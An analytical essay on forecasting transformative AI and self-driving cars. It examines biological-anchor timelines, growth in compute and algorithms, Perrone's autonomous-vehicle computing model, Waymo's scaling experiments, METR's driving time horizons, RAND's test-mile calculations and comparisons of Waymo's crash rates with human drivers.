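Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that the report was mainly useful as a soft upper limit. If brute-force training can work at all, then by the time someone can afford it, somebody will probably have succeeded that way or more cheaply. The limit holds even if the successful machine is nothing like a brain, but it depends on brute force working, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it would. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off at about what GPT-4 would be. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design was a strong contender.

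On the 20 watts, he said he would take energy seriously too if AI had steadily improved as it used more energy, and if there were no better measure. AI had improved that way with computing power. This seems to me the right test of an analogy, but it supports a trend in ability more than any particular endpoint.

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay defended the role of hardware more directly. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, noted that the computing power available to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and human labor by only a few, so computing power probably explained more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any computer, however large, would let Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that each method improves with more computing power only up to a point, and that new methods are valuable mainly because they raise that point.

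Paul Christiano said that with modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won on much less than a thousandth. But the old software could not practically reach the standard of 2015 on any hardware, so the relative importance of hardware and software depends on which year's standard one picks. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued from the chess data that ideas, as well as computing power, must have been scarce, because newer programs play better even on old computers, and earlier programmers would have used those methods if they had thought of them.

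The commenter Gwern thought that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. In Gwern's reading, Moravec held that serious research can start only once the computing is affordable, and that it then takes years more. Moravec's own dates fit this reading, because he expected machines to match people at everything only two decades or more after the hardware arrived. This reading makes Moravec's argument more plausible, but it makes the hardware curve less useful to a forecaster, who still has to guess how long the research will take.

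### What happened after 2020

Cotra raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). One reason was that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, since it could speed up everything else. Another was that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computing as she had assumed.

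The larger error was in predicting how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes John Crox's comparison of Cotra's forecast with Epoch AI's data. Cotra expected "effective compute", the amount of computing in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson in his 2023 revision of her model. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because computing alone grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times or so that Cotra had expected.

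Cotra relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because a simple benchmark is easier for researchers to target directly. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Such an error compounds. Going from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>33</sup> takes 18 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and under ten at 10.7-fold. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got 2030 as the date for AGI. If that is right, Cotra's 2052 forecast was about twenty years too pessimistic, and so was the 2050 date in Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*. The 2030 date is still a forecast, though, and Crox chose the inputs after seeing five years of results.

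Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but it is less clear that he was right about why. Alexander thinks progress since 2020 has come from more computing and measurably better algorithms, not from a new paradigm. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) disagrees, citing models that use more computing to reason through each answer. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much computing for training as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from this extra reasoning, which Cotra's model left out. A commenter on the piece replies that such reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace many more orders of magnitude of training.

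Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-4 is hard to score. Models are now far better than GPT-4, but their developers added new kinds of training rather than only enlarging the old design.

Some later forecasts still rely on computing power but not on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project uses the length of the coding tasks that models can already complete to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection about biology, but it still assumes that a trend in task length will lead to the ability to replace programmers.

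### Hardware, spending and algorithms

The computing used in training runs grows because chips deliver more computing per dollar, companies spend more, and runs last longer. Epoch AI puts the improvement in price-performance at 49% a year, which explains only part of the 3.6-fold annual growth in computing. The remaining growth, about 2.4-fold a year, must come from more money and longer runs. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, then cheaper hardware, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated, accounts for only about a sixth of the growth in effective compute (counted in doublings), while money and time account for over a third and algorithms for nearly half.

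Growth in spending is the part of the trend least likely to last. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover more than training. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach about $10 trillion a year in 2030, which is hardly possible. A forecast that extends the recent pace to 2030 therefore needs some other source of growth.

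Algorithmic progress is the hardest part to measure, and the estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay fixed.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, looks at the price of running models. The price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and about threefold of that remains for algorithms after removing cheaper hardware and the effects of competition.
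- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training needed for a given performance halves every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year, and a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up may be much easier than getting ahead.

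Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that changing the statistical assumptions can shift some estimates nearly tenfold, and that much of the gain may come from better data. With Gundlach's figure of 1.6, algorithms' share drops to about a quarter, and the share from money and time rises to half. Cheaper hardware still accounts for less than a quarter.

These shares understate hardware's contribution if developing good ideas takes powerful computers. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. This supports Shulman's argument, and also Moravec's view that researchers could not have found the programs on 1-MIPS machines.

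### Moravec's paradox

Moravec pictured computing power as water rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination, movement and social life on the peaks. This roughly reverses the order of difficulty for people, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Tasks that are hard for an educated adult are easier for machines than those a small child does without thinking.

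The explanation is that human brains evolved over a very long time to see and move, but hardly at all to do arithmetic. Moravec put a person's speed at general calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, less than a hundred-trillionth of his figure for the whole brain. Early computers could therefore beat anyone at arithmetic, but matching human vision is much harder because seeing is one of the things the brain does best.

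In 2026 AI reached some very difficult mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which some 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Four years earlier, another Astral Codex Ten reader had listed the hypothesis among the problems whose solution would show how long a paradigm shift takes, and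 was "not holding my breath".

The same month, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed questions. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already failed, so these figures don't show how often models misread ordinary pictures. They suggest that models were still weak at visual perception in 2026, even though AI proved famous theorems that year.

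Extra reasoning also helped far less with pictures than with text, which counts against the idea that ability follows computing power. One likely reason is that a mathematician can generate thousands of attempts and use Lean to find the one that works, whereas a model that has misread a picture usually has nothing to check its answer against.

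## Models and experiments linking computing power to driving

Driving is a good test of whether ability follows computing power, because it depends on skills that Moravec ranked among the hardest for computers, such as seeing and moving. It is also one of the few such skills for which someone has estimated an arrival date from computer speeds and researchers have measured how extra computing affects performance.

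### Perrone's computing model

Paul Perrone argues in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2024) that cars able to drive themselves everywhere are probably decades away. He founded and runs Perrone Robotics, so he knows the engineering but also has a business interest in the subject. His model adds up several delays, including the time needed to drive enough test miles to prove a car safe, and the part about computing is independent of the rest.

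Perrone starts from a busy junction with 50 moving road users. He describes each one by ten quantities, such as position and speed, and divides each quantity into 100 levels. One road user can therefore be in 10<sup>20</sup> states, and all 50 together in 10<sup>1000</sup>, which is too many for any computer to check. He therefore turns to a standard problem in computer science, finding routes for many agents so that none of them collide. This problem is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every case exactly without the work growing explosively with the number of agents. Perrone assumes that planning for n road users takes 2<sup>n</sup> operations, or about 10<sup>15</sup> for 50. The car has to plan again every tenth of a second, so it needs about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.

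Perrone puts the computers in 2024 cars at 10<sup>13</sup>. He assumes that their speed doubles every 2.5 years, which is slower than in consumer electronics because parts for cars have to pass long safety tests and survive heat and vibration. The wait is then:

years = 2.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>16</sup>/10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 25

This formula is the same kind as the one AI Impacts used for the brain, but its result is much more sensitive to its inputs. Each extra road user doubles the computation needed, which delays the date by 2.5 years. Nobody can say whether a car should plan for 40 road users or 60. Under this model, computers were already almost fast enough for 40 in 2024, but they won't be fast enough for 60 until about 2074.

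Perrone calls 2<sup>n</sup> an upper bound and reduces it to account for shortcuts that engineers use, such as modeling distant cars coarsely or planning only within the nearby lanes. With his typical values, five shortcuts together cut the work to about 1/1,500. But he also raises the number of road users to 55 for robotaxis, which multiplies the work by 32, and to 60 for private cars, which multiplies it by about 1,000. He estimates a wait of about 20 years for robotaxis and 35 for private cars before computers are fast enough for broad commercial use. For highway trucks and shuttles on fixed routes, he assumes only 25 to 35 road users and estimates no wait.

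Perrone greatly underestimates how much work one of the shortcuts saves. He supposes that only 20 of the 60 road users matter for avoiding a collision, and reduces the work to a third. But in his own formula, going from 60 road users to 20 divides the work by 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion. Planning for 20 would take about ten million operations a second, which a personal computer of the 1990s could manage, so the 20-year and 35-year waits would disappear.

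The route-finding problem is also the wrong one for a car, because it involves finding everyone's routes at once, as though one planner controlled all the traffic. A car controls only itself, so it has to predict roughly what the others will do and find a path that is safe enough. Human drivers do this without solving an NP-hard problem at every junction.

Robotaxis already drive without an exhaustive search. Waymo had covered more than 270 million miles with no driver by the end of June 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles. Perrone knew about Waymo's paid rides in 2024 but considered them close to a pilot project, because the service relied on remote staff and kept to limited areas. He expected it to take about 15 years for computers to become fast enough for a robotaxi service with little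 or no remote help. That date could still turn out right, but a shortage of computing power is no longer a convincing reason to expect it.

### What the computers in cars deliver

Perrone's starting point of 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second also looks too low. Nvidia (2025) lists the speeds of its computers for self-driving cars:

| Year | Computer | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Drive PX 2 | 24 trillion |
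| 2018 | Drive Pegasus | 320 trillion |
| 2021 | Drive Orin | 254 trillion |
| 2024 | Drive Thor | 1,000 trillion |

Even the 2016 model is above 10<sup>13</sup>, and Thor reaches 10<sup>15</sup>, although Nvidia planned to deliver the first general developer kits only in September 2025. Waymo designs its own chips, which together perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second, according to TechRepublic's *Alphabet’s Waymo Unveils Custom Silicon to Power Its Next-Gen Robotaxis*. With a starting point of 10<sup>15</sup> and the same target and growth rate, Perrone's formula gives a wait of about 8 years instead of 25, which moves the date from 2049 to 2032.

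The correction is smaller if it accounts for the number of bits in each number. Thor performs 1,000 trillion operations with 8-bit whole numbers, or 2,000 trillion with 4-bit ones. Epoch AI's method multiplies speed by bits, which makes either figure equivalent to 250 trillion operations on 32-bit numbers and changes the wait to 13 years. Such chips also reach their top speed only on the repetitive multiplication that neural networks need. A search through branching possibilities would depend more on the far slower general-purpose processor beside them.

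That processor has improved at almost exactly Perrone's rate. Nvidia estimates that Thor's is 2.3 times as fast as Orin's from three years earlier, or one doubling every 2.5 years. Over the same three years, neural-network speed doubled every 18 months. Waymo (2026) reports a 20-fold increase in eight years, or one doubling every 22 months. Perrone's growth rate therefore fits exhaustive search, which cars don't attempt, but is too slow for the neural networks they use.

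Computing speed in cars does not double smoothly, however. The speed in the table falls between 2018 and 2021 because Pegasus combined four processors and Orin has one. Tesla's next chip, AI5, should have about ten times the raw computing power of the current AI4, but EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* reports that it will go first to robots and training clusters. Tesla has also dropped AI4.5, the chip it had planned for its cars in between, according to The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*. A popular car's computer can therefore stay at the same speed for years while the best available chip keeps doubling in speed.

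### If driving takes a tenth of a brain

The same target of 10<sup>16</sup> supports an argument for more optimism about software. Driving uses much of what the brain does well, including vision, prediction and the control of movement. If it takes a tenth of the brain's computing power, it needs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s at the top of Carlsmith's range, about a hundred times the roughly 10<sup>14</sup> that self-driving cars had around 2020. Anyone who accepted these numbers should have expected the cars to struggle, however good their software was.

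On this view, self-driving cars were delayed for so long because they lacked the hardware. The delays would then be little evidence of how long software takes once the hardware exists, though people often use them that way when they argue that human-level AI is far away. A forecaster who thinks the cars had a hundredth of the computing power they needed cannot count their failures as separate evidence that the algorithms were poor or slow to learn, because the lack of computing power would already explain the failures.

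But the cars then began to work, using computers that performed at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Either driving takes less than a tenth of a brain's computing power or the brain estimate is too high. By Carlsmith's more likely figure of 10<sup>15</sup>, a tenth of a brain is 10<sup>14</sup>, which Nvidia's computers passed in 2018. By Moravec's figure, it is 10<sup>13</sup>, which they had passed by 2016. If these lower estimates are right, the hardware was ready a few years before robotaxis became common in any city, and something else must have caused the delay.

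The high estimate might still be right, because robotaxis don't yet do everything a human driver does. A person can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, then cope with an unmapped road, heavy snow or a firefighter waving traffic around a burning car. Perhaps driving in a mapped city takes a thousandth of the brain's computing power and driving anywhere takes a tenth. If so, Level 5 might need much faster computers than city robotaxis do. But nobody has measured either fraction, and an estimate that anyone can adjust by a factor of 100 after the event is not much use for forecasting.

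### Waymo's scaling experiments

A more direct approach is to train driving models with different amounts of computing and measure how much they improve. The largest public experiment of this kind is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), which used about 500,000 hours of recorded driving. The models use a map and the recent movements of up to eight road users, including Waymo's own car, to predict where each will go next. They do this one short step at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word.

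The researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. They used seven computing budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and looked for the best mix of model size and data at each. The error of the best models followed this relation:

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + L<sub>∞</sub>

C is the computing used in training, and L is the prediction error, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what the road users did. The exponent b is negative, so as C grows, the first term shrinks and the error approaches a floor, L<sub>∞</sub>. A formula without a floor fitted the results clearly worse.

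The floor might reflect real unpredictability in human behavior, since no amount of computing can reveal whether a pedestrian is about to change her mind. The researchers suspect more ordinary causes, including too little data, overlapping recordings and a simplified description of the scene. If they are right, better data would lower the floor. If human behavior causes the floor, a car has to leave room for actions it can't predict.

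With ten times as much computing, the best driving model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. It is only about a fiftieth the size of the best language model trained with the same amount of computing. A small model runs quickly, which is useful in a car, but driving models need a lot of data for their size. Driving data is slow and expensive to collect, whereas language models can learn from text that people have already written.

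Data on other drivers might help train self-driving models. When the researchers trained models only on the vehicles and people around Waymo's car, the models still learned to predict how the car itself would move. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of recordings of the car. But all the recordings came from Waymo's own vehicles, so the test doesn't show how well footage from other companies' cars would work.

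Predicting recorded traffic is easier than driving, because a wrong prediction doesn't affect what happens next. A car that drifts slightly off course ends up somewhere the human driver never was, and its next decision has to start from there. The researchers therefore also let the models drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. At each step, the model generated 128 possible futures and chose the one closest to the rest, with an adjustment to keep the driving from becoming too timid. It followed that choice for a tenth of a second, then repeated the process. Perrone's planning cycle also lasts a tenth of a second, but it uses 10<sup>15</sup> operations of exhaustive search.

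A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much farther or a much shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training computing increased, again roughly following a power law with a floor. This matters because several earlier studies had found that models with better predictions did not necessarily drive better. Those studies compared models of different designs, whereas Waymo's researchers changed only the scale.

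The paper warns that its range of computing power is too narrow to establish a law for these driving results. Although the experiment never tested these models on a road, Waymo's announcement, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), makes a much stronger claim. It concludes that more data and computing can improve real-world driving, and tells developers they can begin to know this "with certainty".

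Extra computing inside the car also helped. Generating more possible futures, from 8 up to 1,024, made the predictions more accurate, but the gains shrank, and beyond some number of futures, running a larger model worked better. So a faster car computer is useful, but nothing in these results suggests a threshold like Perrone's, below which driving is impossible.

Other experiments mostly found that scale helps, though the gains were more regular in some than in others. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites work by Naumann and colleagues in which multiplying the data by the same factor brought a roughly equal gain each time, both in prediction and in simulated driving. *STELLAR* (2026) found that models that detect objects around the car improved with more computing, but without the strong, regular trend seen in language models. The paper attributes this to the use of labels produced by other software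 and to repetitive driving data, since one stretch of road looks much like another.

### Average error and rare failures

A lower average error doesn't guarantee fewer crashes, because ordinary driving dominates the average. Suppose a model misjudges where other cars will be by 1 meter in normal traffic, and by 50 meters in one situation in a million, such as a car coming the wrong way up a ramp. The rare situation adds only 0.00005 meters to the average. A new version that was 10% better in normal traffic but twice as bad on the ramp would score almost 10% better overall but be more dangerous.

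One of the scores in Waymo's study makes this problem worse. The researchers condensed each model's predictions into 12 possible paths and measured the distance from the true path to the nearest of them. A model can score well even if it gives the true path a very low probability, and a car that relied on the model's most likely path would still be in the wrong place. A second score in the study weights each path by its probability, which makes it a better guide, but it is still an average.

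The training data may contain no examples of the worst situations. Waymo's half a million hours of driving covered about 5.6 million miles. Perrone puts the human death rate at about one per 70 million miles, so human drivers would have caused about 0.08 deaths on average over that distance. Training data from those miles therefore probably doesn't include the moments before a fatal crash.

Waymo's simulated runs are stronger evidence than the averages, because the researchers picked interesting and varied scenarios. But they count a collision and a long hesitation equally as failures, so the total could fall because the larger models hesitated less, even if they hit things just as often.

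Serious failures might also become rarer as training computing grows, but too slowly to help by 2030. If each tenfold increase in computing halved them, making them a thousand times rarer would take ten such increases. If computing grew 3.6-fold a year, as it has for the largest AI models, those increases would take about 18 years. A floor like the one in Waymo's results could stop the improvement earlier.

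Developers can do better than this by choosing their data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues divided driving data into types, measured how quickly each type improved a model's score for obeying driving rules, and kept adding whichever type they expected to raise the score most. Their method beat the alternatives with up to 80% less data.

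If these results hold for deployed cars, a forecast based only on total computing or total miles could be too pessimistic. But the method still needs recordings of the rare events, and its score combines many rules into one number, which can hide a rare but serious mistake. Some failures also begin outside the driving model. The Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for the school bus and passed it only after a person gave the wrong answer.

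### How fast driving software improves

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has compared progress in driving with progress in other fields. It usually measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task that the AI completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs a person to watch the road. An hour of driving counted as an hour-long task, and the system failed if it stopped driving or the driver took over.

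The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that collects reports from owners and two apps. METR converted miles into time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and gave the two equal weight. It then multiplied the average time between disengagements by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If disengagements happen at random every ten hours on average, the car has a 50% chance of driving 6.9 hours without one.

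By this measure, Tesla's system took about 20 months to double its time horizon. For programming, mathematics and science questions, the doubling time was two to six months. METR (2026) later revised its software tests and still found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, about a third of Tesla's. If both rates continued for five years, the time horizon would grow about eightfold for driving and more than 600-fold for software.

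An eightfold improvement may not be enough to remove the driver. Going from one disengagement every 500 miles to one every 500,000, for example, would take about 17 years at Tesla's rate. Applying this rate to the whole industry would suggest that 2030 is much too optimistic for driverless cars.

But the rate is a poor guide to the whole industry. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla and left it out only because it does not publish the necessary data. Tesla owners may also use the system mainly where they expect it to work. They can take over because they are nervous or in a hurry, so a disengagement is often not a near-crash. The other fields also have an advantage because their scores come from benchmarks that are easy to run and to improve on through practice, while Tesla's figures come from real roads, where a mistake can kill someone and developers cannot repeat the attempt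 many times.

Tesla's 20 months is close to the 22 months it took Waymo's car computers to double in speed, but this is probably a coincidence. A Tesla's computer doesn't get faster after the sale unless somebody replaces it, so much of the improvement must have come from better software and more training, which a forecast based on car hardware would leave out.

Tesla may now be improving much faster. UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars* reports that in November 2026 the company began giving early testers version 15 of the software, in which a 3-billion-parameter model generates the car's actions. The model is about 25 times the size of the largest one in Waymo's experiments and runs on the existing AI4 computer. Tesla announced a 25-fold improvement in handling safety-critical situations, which would take nearly eight years at METR's rate. It did not say what it had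 measured or what baseline it used, so the figure cannot replace METR's. If Tesla releases the software widely, which Elon Musk expected in December, owners could report enough miles to compare it with older versions.

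## Test miles and crash records

American drivers cover about 92 million miles for every road death. A driverless car ten times as dangerous would still average about nine million miles between deaths, so even several million miles without a death would be weak evidence that a car was as safe as a human driver. Demonstrating that level of safety therefore takes a long time, even when the car already has it.

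### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by the research institute RAND, calculated how much driving would be enough. They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen at random at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving R miles without one is e<sup>−λR</sup>. A clean record shows with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers if a car at exactly the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

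e<sup>−λR</sup> = 0.05, so R = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to do this, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). At the same average speed of about 25 mph, a fleet the size of Waymo's today could do it in about four months. No developer was close in 2016. Automotive Fleet quotes Paddock as saying that no one had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would prove nothing. Human drivers have a 90% chance of covering 10 million miles without a death.

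The 275 million miles are a minimum, since a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Showing that a car is better than human drivers, not just as good, can take far more miles. If the car's true death rate is 20% lower, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over 5 billion miles and the car about 44, a gap barely too large to attribute to chance. The requirement falls if human drivers get worse. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the 275 million miles to about 224 million.

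The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout. But developers change their software all the time, so most of the miles in a long record were driven with versions that are no longer in use.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release. Waymo collected most of its driverless miles while running a taxi service, so a forecast that adds decades of test driving before the first paid ride is too pessimistic. Regulators could still demand evidence from that much driving before allowing driverless cars everywhere.

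### Reliability growth

Perrone's forecast, whose computing model gave waits of 20 to 35 years, also includes a model of testing. It assumes that cars become safer as they drive, because engineers fix the cause of each failure. After t test miles, which may include simulated ones, Perrone puts the death rate per mile at:

λ(t) = αst<sup>−β</sup>

Here α is the rate of fatal failures at the start, s is the average number of deaths in each, and β measures how quickly the rate falls. Solving for the miles needed to reach a target rate λ gives:

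R = (αs/λ)<sup>1/β</sup>

In Perrone's example, α is 0.01, s is 2 and the target λ is one death per 100 million miles, so αs/λ is two million. If β is 0.5, the cars need two million squared, or 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, miles. If β is 0.3, they need about 10<sup>21</sup> miles. The table adds two higher values of β and compares each result with the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year.

| β | Miles needed | Time at the rate of all US driving |
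|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 20 seconds |
| 0.7 | 1 billion | 3 hours |
| 0.5 | 4 trillion | 15 months |
| 0.3 | 10<sup>21</sup> | 300 million years |

A modest change in β determines whether the required test miles have already been driven or never will be. This exponent also determines how much an error in the other inputs changes the required mileage. Perrone suggests that α might be 0.0001 for a more mature system, a hundredth of the value in his example. With β at 0.5, this reduces the required mileage by a factor of 10,000, to 400 million miles.

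Waymo's record fits an α of 0.0001 much better than 0.01. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Taken literally, an α of 0.01 means a fatal failure every 100 miles at the start, and with β at 0.5 the model predicts more than a hundred deaths in a fleet's first 50 million miles. With α at 0.0001, it predicts one to three, so a record of zero would not be very surprising. Waymo had also tested its cars with safety drivers and in simulation, which may explain part of the gap between the predictions and the record.

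Perrone adds a final test of the finished system, using the same reasoning as RAND's calculation. Showing a death rate half the human one, with the mileage doubled again as a safety margin, would take about 844 million miles without a death. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, its total would reach 844 million in the spring of 2029. If nobody dies and the early miles still count, even this strict standard does not by itself push the date past 2030.

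### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers need far fewer miles to compare injury rates. Waymo's own researchers wrote the largest studies. In one, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

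Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
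| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of traffic in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the roughly 32% that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. Both the Waymo and human figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

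Waymo compares itself with human drivers by counting vehicles in crashes, not crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. When two human drivers hit each other, both have had a crash, so counting each crash only once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The result for serious injuries depends on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in three such crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Luck could easily explain a count as low as three, but even a true rate nearly three times as high would still be 85% below the human one.

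### Independent analyses and criticisms

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They used the crash reports that driverless car companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These include contacts too minor for most people to report, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They decided that such a person would or might have reported 22% of the 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from all companies.

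Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo supplied the mileage, but the IIHS researchers chose their own method and benchmark.

Hughes (2026) is skeptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, noting that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers excluded. They judged another 308 crashes of driverless Waymo cars too minor to report, and counting all of them would make Waymo's rate almost twice the human one. But Waymo's rate would reach the human rate only if the researchers had misjudged about 139 of the 308. Across all companies, only 16% of the crashes they judged too minor involved the police at all, so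 an error large enough to reverse the result seems unlikely.

Small crash counts are a bigger problem for results on specific types of crash. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes. The true rate could plausibly be from about 60% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger data set has nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

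In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo puts its injury crash rate there 90% below that of human drivers, while IIHS found its rate of police-reportable crashes only 35% lower. For human drivers in the area, IIHS gives a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources nearly agree once Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes is removed. Most of the difference in San Francisco is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems fairer, but even against the IIHS benchmark, its cars' rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about half the human rate.

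Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody is inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify federal crash reports from all companies and compared them with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

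This explains at most part of Waymo's advantage. Its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and they opened 95% less often per mile than those of human-driven cars. Putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, unless the empty cars add traffic. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second.

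Insurance claims data doesn't depend on which crashes are reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study in which Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer vehicles explains little of Waymo's advantage. However, Waymo took part in this study too.

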